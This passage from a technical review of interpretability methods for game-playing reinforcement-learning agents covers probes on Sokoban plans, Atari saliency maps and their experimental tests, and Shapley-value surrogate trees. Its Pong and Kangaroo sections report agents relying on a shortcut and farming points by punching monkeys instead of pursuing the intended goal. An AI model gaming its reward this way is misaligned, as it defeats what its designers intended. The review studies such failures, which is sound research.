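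Unlike the chess labels, these labels changed during training because they record what the agent does. If an agent moves at random, its future moves can't be predicted, so even a perfect readout of its features would score badly. As its play becomes more purposeful, the labels become easier to predict, and F1 can rise for that reason alone. Repeating the raw-input baseline at each checkpoint would show how much of the rise this explains. The link with extra thinking time supports the idea that the agent was learning to plan, but both measures could also improve because the agent was getting better at the game.

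A probe's score can rise even without further training. In the finished agent, F1 increased over the 15 extra passes while the network's weights and the board stayed the same. As the agent kept computing, its features matched its later moves more closely.

### Reading the plan from single channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that some of this information can be read without a probe. They studied another Sokoban agent with the same kind of network, which received a small colour image of the board instead of symbolic planes. They inspected all 96 channels in its three layers by hand and labelled 75. Twenty channels each mark squares from which a box will be pushed in one direction, and ten do the same for the agent's movement. Another 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels.

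Erasing what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps lowered the agent's success rate by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to change the agent's next action, using either particular channels or a probe. For box movement, this worked in 86.3 per cent of cases with the channels and 82.5 per cent with a probe. For the agent's own movement, it worked in 53.2 per cent with the channels and 20.7 per cent with a probe. They conclude that probes find a predictive rather than a causal representation, because probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

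Suppose two channels track a box's next move with equal but independent noise, and later layers use only the first. The best linear probe weights both channels equally, because averaging them cancels some of the noise. Adding the probe's vector to the features then changes both channels equally, but the change to the second has no effect.

Still, "not causal" is too strong a description of probe directions, which can have a causal effect even if they are less precise than single channels. The difference for box movement is small compared with the reported uncertainty of 2 to 2.5 points on each figure, and the probe vectors in the previous study reliably changed the agent's route.

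When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, some channels hold the second push in advance, and others take it over once the first is complete. The earlier probes could not have found this, because they were trained on Bush and colleagues' box label, which records only the next push from each square.

Once Taufeeque and colleagues knew which channels hold the plan, they could trace how the weights build it. The encoder first activates path channels next to boxes and targets. Small filters then extend the path one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same filters pass back along the path, erasing its last few steps so that another route can develop. If two directions compete at a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and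 "right" box channels in a level with two equally good routes, both channels stayed active. Strengthening the path-extending filters by a factor of 1.4 let the agent, which was trained on 10 by 10 boards, solve a 40 by 40 level.

This account comes mainly from one trained network, but Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main components in four others. It goes further than a list of decodable concepts because it identifies which weights write the features and which read them. This was easier because each of the network's channels has a value for every square of the board.

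### Hiding well with features that reveal little

In *Visual Hide and Seek*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2019) trained agents to avoid a pursuer in a simulated 3D space with obstacles, using first-person images. A convolutional encoder fed the actor and the critic, and PPO trained them from random weights. They trained seven versions, which differed in the hider's speed, the pursuer's behaviour, the layout of the space and whether the hider earned a small extra reward for staying out of sight.

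After training, the researchers probed the middle layers for whether the hider could see the pursuer and whether the pursuer could see the hider. The table gives the share of games in which the hider was never caught and the accuracy of each probe on the trained policy and on a policy with random weights.

| Version | Never caught (%) | Pursuer in view: trained / untrained (%) | Hider visible: trained / untrained (%) |
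|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 45.4 | 90.8 / 76.8 | 75.2 / 64.4 |
| Faster hider | 34.0 | 89.7 / 72.9 | 77.9 / 60.2 |
| Faster hider, visibility reward | 33.0 | 78.1 / 72.2 | 63.2 / 60.0 |
| Random pursuer | 22.7 | 96.4 / 77.8 | 94.6 / 64.9 |
| Visibility reward | 18.6 | 95.8 / 77.5 | 94.9 / 66.2 |
| Random pursuer and layout | 17.5 | 95.9 / 79.1 | 95.0 / 71.2 |
| Slower hider | 1.0 | 83.5 / 78.3 | 81.1 / 68.9 |

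The fast hider with the visibility reward was the third best at avoiding capture but had the lowest score on both probes. Its reward depended on whether it was visible, yet its features predicted this only three points better than an untrained network's did. Without the untrained baseline, a score of 78 per cent for spotting the pursuer might look respectable.

Chen, Song and colleagues suggest that a strong agent has less need to learn about its surroundings, while a moderately handicapped one is forced to. They fitted a curve on which probe accuracy rises and then falls as survival time increases. The rising part depends on a single policy, the slow hider, so the evidence for an ideal level of handicap is weak. The untrained scores also vary between versions, which suggests that the images were easier to probe in some versions. Even so, the result is a clear reason not to rank policies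 by probe accuracy. A fast hider may survive by moving away constantly, whether or not anyone can see it. A linear probe on the middle layers would also miss information that is nonlinear or appears only later in the network.

### Why an old probe can fail on a new checkpoint

All the checkpoint results above come from probes retrained at each checkpoint. Training a probe once and applying it to every later checkpoint would take less compute, but a drop in its score could then have more than one cause.

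In the paddle game, the features at the first checkpoint are the ball's position and the score, and a probe for the ball's position learns to output z₁. Further training mixes the features by M, and the head adjusts so that every action stays the same. With the ball at 3 and the score at 7, the old probe now outputs z′₁, which is 10. With the score at 50, it outputs 53. A retrained probe, 2·z′₁ − z′₂, gives 3 in both cases. The features still contain the ball's position and the policy uses it as before, but the old probe no longer recovers it.

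This failure can go unnoticed if the test frames are too similar. For example, if the score is 0 in all of them, z′₁ equals the ball's position, so the old probe still reads the position perfectly.

A change of scale alone can also lower an old probe's R². If the ball feature doubles, the probe reads positions 2, 3 and 4 as 4, 6 and 8. The readings are still perfectly correlated with the ball's position, but R² falls from 1 to −13.5 because it penalizes the size of the errors. Real training can produce such shifts. The constant part of the features shrank early in Norton's trained encoders, and the inputs to the last hidden layer kept growing in the PPO agents that Moalla and colleagues studied.

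A probe can also fail because it relied on the wrong feature from the start. A probe for the ball's position, for example, might have used the paddle's position instead. If the policy then changed so that the paddle no longer followed the ball, the probe would fail even if the ball feature had stayed the same.

To distinguish these cases, an experimenter can run both checkpoints on the same recorded frames, using labels that depend only on the frame. Chess positions labeled with Stockfish's scores would work, but the Sokoban labels would not, because they depend on what each checkpoint does next. If the old probe fails on the later checkpoint but a retrained one succeeds, the information is still linearly decodable, in a different form. If both fail, the information may be gone or may now be encoded nonlinearly. A high SVCCA similarity between the checkpoints would make it less likely that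 the information was lost, though SVCCA could miss a feature with little variance.

Interventions need the same care, because adding the old probe's vector, (1, 0), changes both readouts after the mixing, whereas before the mixing it changed only the ball readout.

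## Atari agents: saliency maps and tests of what they claim

Probing requires a list of concepts and a label for every input. In several early studies of Atari agents, researchers instead looked for patterns in a trained network and then decided what the patterns meant. Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, did this with deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the future reward of each action and pick the action with the highest estimate. They recorded the 512 activations of the last hidden layer in 120,000 game states. They then used t-SNE to plot each state as a point on a two-dimensional map, with similar activations close together, and inspected the game screens in each cluster.

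In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A tunnel through the wall lets the ball bounce above it, so the player scores quickly. The DQN's states formed separate clusters for digging a tunnel on the left, having the ball above the wall, and having the ball below it.

Such clusters show that the last layer responds differently to these situations, but not that the difference affects which action the agent chooses. In Seaquest, a submarine shoots enemies, collects divers and has to surface for oxygen, and it loses a life if it surfaces without a diver. States with a diver on board formed their own clusters, but the agent's estimates of future reward were no higher in them. The diver could still have influenced the agent's choices, because a feature can change which action has the highest estimate without raising the estimates overall. An experimenter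 could test this by deleting the diver from a saved game state and checking whether the submarine still surfaces.

### Blurring the screen one patch at a time

Most earlier saliency maps for game-playing agents used the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) found these maps hard to read because the gradient can point towards changes that no real game screen would contain. Covering part of the screen with a grey square adds new edges to the image, so they blurred a small patch instead, which removes detail and adds little.

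Their agents received an 80 by 80 grey image at each step and had a recurrent layer that carries information over from earlier frames. Let I be the current frame, A(I) a blurred copy of it, and M a mask that is close to 1 at the pixel (i, j) and falls towards 0 further away. The altered frame blends the two copies pixel by pixel:

I′ = I · (1 − M) + A(I) · M

Suppose the ball's pixels have a brightness of 1 in the frame and 0.2 in the blurred copy. At the centre of the mask, where M is 1, a ball pixel's brightness drops to 0.2. Five pixels away, M is 0.61, so the brightness drops to 0.39 × 1 + 0.61 × 0.2, or about 0.51.

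The network then processes both frames. Write u for its logits, the raw scores that a softmax converts into action probabilities. The saliency of the patch is

S(i, j) = ½ · ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at every fifth pixel across and down, then enlarged the grid of scores and laid it over the screen in colour. Replacing the logits with the value estimate gives a separate map for the critic.

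For example, an agent might have logits of 2.0 for up, 0.5 for stay and 1.0 for down, which makes the probability of up 0.63. The table gives invented results for blurring each of three patches.

| Blurred patch | Logits (up, stay, down) | S | Probability of up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 1.2, 0.7, 1.4 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Empty background | 2.0, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.64 |
| Score display | 3.0, 1.5, 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.63 |

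The score display is the brightest region on this map, although blurring it leaves every action probability unchanged. The blur changes all the logits by the same amount, which raises the saliency score S but has no effect on the softmax. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because the resulting maps were sharper. Squaring the logit differences also removes their sign, so the map doesn't show which action a patch favours.

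### Maps from successive stages of training

Greydanus and colleagues saved their agents every ten million frames and made saliency maps for each saved version, using the same screens from fully trained agents' games. In Breakout, the early maps were diffuse. Later, the actor's map concentrated on the ball and paddle, and the critic's on the upper left corner, where the agent digs its tunnel. In Space Invaders, half-trained agents fired upwards without aiming, and their maps highlighted the shield above the ship, while the maps of later versions highlighted individual targets. In Pong, saliency shifted only slightly towards the ball.

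S depends on both the encoder and the policy head, so a change in the map does not show which of them changed. In the paddle game, suppose blurring the ball shifts the ball feature by 1. If the head's weight on that feature is 2, the action changes by 2 and S is 2. If the weight is 0, S is 0, even though the encoder detects the ball equally well. Reversing the controls changes the weight from 2 to −2 but leaves the map unchanged. The overall size of the logits can also grow during training, which brightens the whole map.

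### An agent with planted hints

Greydanus and colleagues also tested the method on agents whose shortcut they already knew. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that marked the action a strong expert agent would most probably choose. They trained one group of agents to imitate the expert with these hints available, and a control group with random values in the same pixels. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

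In all three games, the hint pixels lit up only in the maps of agents that had useful hints. The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one Breakout agent from each group and asked which had the more robust strategy. The share who chose the control agent rose from 35.5 per cent without the maps to 58.1 per cent with them.

This shows that the method can find a region the policy uses, but it was an easy case because the hints were separate from everything else on the screen and had only one possible use. A shortcut that relies on an object the agent should be watching anyway would not stand out in the same way.

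### From maps to predictions

By 2019, researchers often cited saliency maps as evidence of what an agent had learned. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 of them. Forty of the claims explained the agent's behaviour, but only three came with more direct experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

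To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues rewrote them in a standard form: concept X is salient, so the agent has learned representation R, which results in behaviour B. Each claim then implies how the saliency should change when the game changes. They changed the games using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which an experimenter can set the position of every object. Toybox changes the game state and draws an ordinary screen from it, whereas blurring changes only the image. The agents learned Breakout and Amidar with A2C, and the researchers made saliency maps using gradients, blurring and the hiding of whole objects.

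In Breakout, the tunnel through the bricks was highly salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the saliency should follow the tunnel when the wall moves sideways. Instead, the saliency weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when the wall moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left along with the wall did not restore the original saliency pattern.

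This rules out a general response to tunnels, at least in the saliency maps. But an agent that had only ever dug its tunnel in one place could still have learned to aim there. The researchers also measured saliency rather than where the ball went, so the experiment doesn't directly test aiming.

Amidar is a maze game in which the player has to cover every passage while avoiding enemies. In the agent's saliency maps, the score display was often as salient as the player. Zahavy and colleagues had also found salient score pixels in DQN maps, and suspected that the network based its estimates on them. To test whether the Amidar agent used the score to guide its route, Atrey and colleagues held the displayed score fixed, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers.

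All four changes reduced the reward, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the display stayed much the same. Correlations between the changes in saliency and reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. The prediction that saliency would vary with behaviour therefore failed.

The experiment also shows that the agent uses the displayed score, since altering the score changed how the agent played. It leaves open whether the score guides the route or unfamiliar numbers disrupt the network. Displaying the score from a different point on the usual route would distinguish between these explanations. If the score guides the agent, it should make the turn it normally makes at that score.

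The third test examined whether enemies were more salient when they were closer to the player, as they appeared to be. Such a pattern would suggest that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. Over 1,000 frames, saliency rose as distance fell for only one of the five enemies. That correlation was modest (r = −0.275) and disappeared when the researchers moved the enemy themselves. (The published coefficient of −0.298 for another enemy is probably a misprint for −0.0298, which fits its p-value of 0.35.) The agent may still avoid nearby enemies, because the test measured only whether saliency depends on distance.

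### Why a salient region need not be the cause

A bright patch on a blur map shows that blurring those pixels changes the output on that frame. Claims about tunnels and threats go beyond this evidence, because the same pixels carry several kinds of information. The pixels of a Breakout tunnel show that there is a gap, where it is and how many bricks remain, and blurring them disturbs all three. Atrey and colleagues concluded that the tunnel's saliency depended heavily on its location.

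The game would also never produce the blurred frame, so the network may be responding to an unfamiliar image rather than to the missing information. And the map describes the output on a single frame, while a strategy such as aiming takes many frames.

A dark region in a saliency map can also mislead. Suppose a Pong policy estimates the ball's height once from the ball and once from the opponent's paddle, then moves to the larger estimate. If both estimates are 5 and blurring either object lowers its estimate to 3, the policy still moves to 5. Both objects stay dark on the map, although the policy depends on both. Shapley values, used in the Ms. Pac-Man study in the next section, address this by averaging each feature's effect over combinations of the other features. The CoinRun study after it applies attribution to an internal layer instead of the pixels.

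Memory can have the same effect. Greydanus and colleagues blurred only the current frame, so their agents could still have remembered the ball's position from earlier frames. When the ball approached their strong Pong agent, the saliency map highlighted almost only the agent's own paddle. They took this as a sign that the agent had learned a fixed routine for a predictable opponent, but a remembered ball position might produce the same map.

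### The opponent's paddle in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports that agents learned a shortcut in Pong, where the only moving objects are a ball and two paddles. These agents receive a list of objects instead of pixels and compute relations such as the distance between two objects. A decision tree then selects the action, so a person can read the reason for each move. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

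The opponent's program makes its paddle follow the ball with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the paddle and ball had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle is a steadier guide to the ball's height.

The researchers then altered the game to see whether agents trained from pixels had learned the same shortcut. In one version, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. Pixel agents trained with PPO averaged 16.4 out of a possible 21 points in ordinary Pong. With the opponent hidden, they fell to about the level of random play, which scores −20.7 in the ordinary game. The saliency maps did not reveal the problem, because they highlighted both paddles and the ball, as expected for a sensible player.

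The ball could be salient without the policy using its height. For example, a policy might move to the opponent's height whenever the ball is heading its way. Blurring the ball would change the action, so the saliency map would highlight the ball, even though the policy would be using only the ball's direction.

An invisible opponent also makes the screen unfamiliar, which could account for part of the drop. A fairer test keeps the opponent visible but stops it from moving after it returns the ball. This keeps all three objects on the screen and breaks only the link between the ball and the opponent's paddle. A low score still doesn't show what the agent is doing instead. If the shortcut explanation is right, the agent's paddle should follow the opponent's when an experimenter places the opponent's paddle at several heights and keeps the ball in the same position.

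The shortcut was not necessary for good play. When Delfosse and colleagues left the opponent out of the list of objects, their inspectable agent averaged 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 with the opponent included. It could also play against the invisible opponent.

### Other altered games

The same research group later extended these tests to other games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025). They altered Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game ran, and tested trained agents on about 30 variations of 17 games. Most variations were meant to be no harder than the original. The table gives typical scores before and after some of the changes. IMPALA is an actor-critic method that gathers experience from many copies of the game at once.

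| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout: all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing: player's figure red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved by three pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
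| Kangaroo: enemies removed | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

The two Breakout rows show how such changes can narrow down what a policy uses. Changing the colour of the bricks hardly affects how well the DQN and PPO agents play, but they can barely play when the paddle and ball change colour.

In Pong, IMPALA lost only a few points, so agents don't always learn to depend on the opponent's movement. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's training method may explain its robustness. Its encoder could also be responsible, but the two agents are hard to compare because the paper describes the PPO agent's encoder as the standard small network in one place and as IMPALA-style in another.

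Kangaroo needs a different explanation. The player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys because this earns more points. Without monkeys, that strategy earns nothing. The score of zero shows that the agents never learned the intended goal, but it is little evidence of which visual features they use.

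The study also had more than 120 people play 15 of the games, each trying one variation of one game. Average scores rose in 13 games, which suggests that most of the changes did not make the games harder. The comparison with the agents is uneven, though, because people could keep learning during their 15 minutes on the altered game, while the agents' weights stayed fixed.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

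Atrey and colleagues would keep saliency maps as an exploratory tool for suggesting explanations, which experiments then have to test. For example, nobody would have thought to alter the score display in Amidar if a saliency map hadn't highlighted it.

Maps can also help with debugging. Greydanus and colleagues had agents that played Ms. Pac-Man badly, and the maps showed that the agents were not tracking the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found no direct penalty for being caught by a ghost. But maps can miss a flaw, as in Pong, where the agent's map looked like a good player's and a decision tree revealed the shortcut instead.

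*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) evaluates saliency methods that, like blurring, alter the input. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes that an explanation should preserve the agent's reward rather than its actions. A second network learns a mask that hides part of the screen. The trained policy picks one action from the full screen and another from the masked one, and the mask is good if both actions bring the same reward. Gradients cannot pass from the game's reward back through the chosen action, so the method trains the mask by reinforcement learning. An extended version compares rewards over several steps.

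The two standards differ whenever several actions would work equally well. After the strong Pong agent hit a winning shot, its saliency centred on the ball, although neither paddle could affect the outcome any more. A mask that only has to preserve the reward could hide the ball at that point.

Such a mask is informative only if it hides as much as possible, because a mask that hides nothing always preserves the reward. In ordinary Pong, a mask that hid the ball throughout a rally without lowering the reward would have been strong evidence of the paddle shortcut. But matching rewards can miss information that the policy uses, because a feature that changes the action but not the reward would count as irrelevant.

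## Sixteen unnamed features in Ms. Pac-Man: Shapley values and surrogate policies

Saliency maps and masks describe a policy in terms of pixels. When an encoder's output is short enough, researchers can instead score every number in it and fit a simple rule that maps them to actions. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) does this for agents that play two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner. The agents' convolutional encoder compresses four 84 by 84 frames, or 28,224 pixel values, into 16 features, F1 to F16. Shapley values score how much each feature contributes to the action. A surrogate policy, such as a decision tree, then imitates the trained policy from the same 16 features. A person can follow a decision from the features to the action without knowing what any feature responds to.

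### Dividing the credit between features

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the players are the features and the winnings are the policy's output, such as the probability of an action. Write v(C) for the output when the policy has only the features in the set C. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ],

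summed over every set C that leaves out i. In other words, reveal the features one at a time in a random order and note how much the output changes when feature i appears. Its Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders. The values of all the features add up to the difference between the output with every feature and the output with none.

Two features have only two orders, so

φ₁ = ½ [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v({1,2}) − v({2}) ].

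The Pong policy from the previous section moves to the larger of two estimates of the ball's height. Both estimates are 5, and each drops to 3 when its object is hidden. So v(∅) is 3, while v({1}), v({2}) and v({1,2}) are all 5. This gives φ₁ = ½(5 − 3) + ½(5 − 5) = 1, and φ₂ is also 1. Each object gets half the credit, whereas the saliency map gave them none.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the output for every possible subset of features. Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, which a computer can evaluate, but 28,224 pixels have far too many.

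### What to put in place of a missing feature

A network trained on 16 numbers cannot run on five, so a missing feature needs a replacement value. An experimenter can draw it from other frames without regard to the features that remain. The alternative is to draw only values that occur together with the remaining ones. Qian and colleagues chose the latter, called on-manifold replacement:

v(C) = Σ Pr(s′ | s_C) · π(s′),

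where s_C holds the remaining features, the sum runs over all states s′, and π is the policy. Their reason is that independent replacement can produce combinations the agent never encounters.

The choice matters most when features are correlated. Suppose the agent in the paddle game always keeps its paddle under the ball, so z₁ (the ball) and z₂ (the paddle) are always equal, and they take the values 1, 2 and 3 equally often. The table gives the scores on a frame where both features are 3, for two policy heads that act identically on every frame of actual play.

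| Head | Replacement | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | φ₁ | φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2·z₁ | Independent | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 2·z₁ | On-manifold | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 12·z₁ − 10·z₂ | Independent | 4 | 16 | −6 | 6 | 12 | −10 |
| 12·z₁ − 10·z₂ | On-manifold | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

With on-manifold replacement, the paddle feature gets half the credit even when its weight in the head is zero, because the paddle's position reveals the ball's. A high score therefore doesn't show that the policy uses a feature. Independent replacement correctly gives the unused feature a score of 0, but for the other head it gives large scores of opposite sign. These come from frames that never occurred in training, such as one with the ball at 3 and the paddle at 1.

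Features computed from the same Ms. Pac-Man screen are very likely to be correlated, so the published scores cannot show which features the policy uses and which are only correlated with those. Changing one feature at a time inside the network and checking whether the action changes would help to distinguish them.

Policies that output a single action create a further problem, because the formula then averages action numbers, which are only labels. If half the matching states lead to action 6 and half to action 8, the average is 7, which is a different joystick movement. Averaging the probability of one particular action avoids this, and Qian and colleagues give that version for policies that output probabilities.

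### Fitting the surrogate

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026), the predecessor to *ReShap*, used Shapley values to help build the surrogate. It extended SILVER, a method for simple tasks with two actions, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Qian and Zhao grouped the states by their 16 Shapley values into as many clusters as the game has actions. For each pair of clusters, they picked the state most nearly equidistant from the two centres and recorded the policy's action there. They trained the surrogate only on these boundary points.

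Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which form 36 pairs, so the surrogate had to learn a policy over 16 features from 36 examples. The clusters didn't match the actions well either. The PPO agent chose only four of the nine actions at its 36 boundary points.

*ReShap* dropped this step. Qian and colleagues ran each trained agent for 1,000 episodes and fitted the surrogates to every state the agent visited and the action it took there. The Shapley values now serve only as a separate description of the policy.

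The study compared three kinds of surrogate policy. A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. Linear regression computes a single weighted sum and rounds it to the nearest action number, which again treats labels as quantities.

### One decision in Ms. Pac-Man

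For one example state of the PPO agent, the published tree works as follows:

1. F13 is 6.81, above the threshold of 0.81, so go right.
2. F7 is 0.00, below 1.97, so go left.
3. F11 is 11.71, below 20.08, so go left and choose action 7.

This last group contains 76,141 of the recorded states, and the policy chose action 7 in 75,899 of them, or 99.7 per cent. The other surrogates are consistent with this. The logistic regression gives F13 a large positive weight for action 7 and a negative weight for each of the other three actions the agent took.

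These results show what tends to happen when F13 is high, but not what makes it high. The cause could be a ghost to the left, a cluster of pellets, Ms. Pac-Man's own position or some mixture of these, and nobody has found out which. Qian and colleagues also used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to explain the decision in words. They asked for a reason in terms of the game, but the model's answer was that F13 exceeded its threshold while F7 and F11 fell below theirs.

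Even the link from F13 to the action is only a correlation. If two features rise and fall together, the tree will split on whichever separates the recorded actions slightly better, but the policy may depend on the other. Lowering F13 from 6.81 to 0.5 inside the network and checking whether the agent still picks action 7 would test this link. Moving a ghost in the game and checking whether F13 changes would test the link from the screen to F13.

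Qian and colleagues cut the published trees to three levels so that people could read them, but measured game performance with the full trees.

### Lunar Lander, where every input has a name

In Lunar Lander, the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it gently between two flags. Its inputs are eight physical quantities: horizontal and vertical position, the two velocities, tilt, rotation speed, and whether each leg touches the ground. For the PPO agent, one path down the tree runs:

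1. Vertical velocity is −0.580, below −0.05.
2. Rotation speed is −0.050, below 0.02.
3. Vertical velocity is also below −0.1, so fire the main engine.

When a lander agent brakes because the craft is falling fast, anyone can judge whether that is sensible and predict what should happen if the fall were slower. Vertical velocity also has the highest average Shapley value for all three agents (DQN, A2C and PPO), although some of that credit may belong to altitude, because a lander usually slows down as it nears the ground.

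Qian and colleagues suggest that this readability helps offset the opacity of the Atari features. It is hard to see how, since the Lunar Lander agents have no image encoder and do not help anyone interpret F13. The comparison does show that the difficulty lies in the unnamed inputs, because the same kind of tree is easy to understand when its inputs have names.

### Playing well and agreeing with the policy

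Fidelity is the share of states in which the surrogate and the original policy choose the same action:

F = (1/|S|) Σ 1[ π̂(s) = π(s) ],

where π̂ is the surrogate, S is the set of states, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Return is the total reward the surrogate earns when it plays by itself. The table shows each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original policy's.

| Game | Agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
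|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Road Runner | PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Road Runner | DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander | PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar Lander | A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| Lunar Lander | DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

Trees did very well on the Atari games. Linear regression failed completely in Road Runner, where its single numerical output has to represent 18 actions. It also crashed the lander.

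Higher fidelity does not always bring a higher return. For the DQN agent in Lunar Lander, the tree matched the policy in 78.0 per cent of states but earned 45.6 per cent of the policy's return, while logistic regression matched it in 73.0 per cent of states and earned 198.4 per cent. Qian and Zhao had also found that a tree with 54.7 per cent fidelity in Road Runner outscored the DQN agent it imitated.

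Fidelity counts errors in every state equally, but some errors affect the outcome of the game more than others. A surrogate that errs in 5 per cent of states can crash every time if those states come just before touchdown, while many errors high above the ground may do no harm. Errors also take the surrogate into states that the original policy never visited and that its training therefore didn't cover.

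Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure and fidelity as a secondary one. That makes sense for an engineer who wants to replace the network with a simpler controller. But a surrogate that lands twice as well as the DQN agent is a poor guide to why the agent lands badly, because it doesn't reproduce the agent's mistakes.

Fidelity, like probe accuracy, needs a baseline. If a policy chose one action in 78 per cent of states, a surrogate that always chose that action would reach 78 per cent fidelity without using any features. In the extreme case, the A2C agents in the Atari games, one agent chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded Ms. Pac-Man states and the other chose action 4 in all 278,159 Road Runner states. A tree with a single leaf copies either agent perfectly, and the Shapley values for both agents are close to zero. Qian and colleagues rightly say that these cases provide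 no information about the surrogates. The cases also don't show that the features had no influence, because the agents always took their most probable action, and its probability could have varied with the screen without another action overtaking it.

### The study with 50 participants

Qian and colleagues also tested whether people could use the tree for the Ms. Pac-Man PPO agent. They gave 50 participants the tree and four sets of feature values, and asked which action the tree would choose. They recorded the answers and response times, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. They report the results in charts, without stating averages, and conclude that the method preserves human comprehension and trust.

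The questions do not fit the published tree. All four give values only for F2, F4 and F12, but the tree starts with F13, so a participant could not have got past the first step. The values are also mostly in the thousands (in the first question, F2 is 6,909.615, F4 is 2,007.798 and F12 is 15,111.683), while the thresholds on the path described above are 0.81, 1.97 and 20.08.

The questions do fit the predecessor's tree, which first compares F12 with 14,173.283. Its published path continues with F4 at 2,304.729 and F2 at 6,694.608, and the values in the second question follow this path to action 7. *ReShap* also says that the researchers chose the tree because it outperforms the PPO policy, but in its own results the tree matches the policy almost exactly. The earlier tree did perform slightly better than the policy.

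The most likely explanation is that the questions came from the earlier project, whose study had 30 participants. If so, the 50 participants' answers are about a different tree from the one in the paper. Until this discrepancy is resolved, the study is not evidence about the new tree.

Even with matching questions, the task would measure only whether people can compare numbers with thresholds. Someone who has never seen Ms. Pac-Man could get every answer right. It would be more informative to show participants a game screen and have them predict what the agent will do next, both with and without the tree.

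### Feature 13 in another training run

The two papers also illustrate that a feature's number identifies it only within its own training run. In the later PPO agent, F13 is the first feature the tree tests. In the earlier agent, F13 is 0 in all ten boundary points printed in the paper and has no term in the regression formula fitted to all 36 points. F5 has a term in the earlier formula but not in the later one.

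Different pixel scaling could explain why the earlier values are so much larger, but it would not normally activate a feature that was always zero, so the researchers probably retrained the agents. The A2C agents' behavior also suggests this, since the earlier one chose at least three different actions in Ms. Pac-Man and the later one always chose action 8.

Units can swap places without changing any action, so the same 16 features could appear in about 21 trillion orders, and training makes no order more likely than another. Different runs may also learn different features. Qian and Zhao remark that features numbered above 10 contributed most in Ms. Pac-Man, while lower-numbered ones also mattered in Road Runner, but this pattern has no meaning because the numbering is arbitrary.

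If someone discovered what F13 responds to, the resulting name would be known to apply only to that agent at that checkpoint. To use it for another training run, a researcher would have to pass the same recorded frames through both encoders and look for a feature, or a combination of features, in the second that rises and falls with F13.

### Asking a vision-language model

Both papers propose using vision-language models, which process images and text together, to give the features meaning, but neither specifies the details. One approach would be to show such a model the frames with the highest and lowest values of F13 and ask how the two sets differ.

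The model's answer would be a hypothesis. If ghosts tend to be near Ms. Pac-Man whenever few pellets remain, the answer may be "ghosts" even though the feature responds to the pellets. A researcher could check the name by using it to predict F13 on new frames, and then by moving the ghosts in the game while keeping the pellets fixed.

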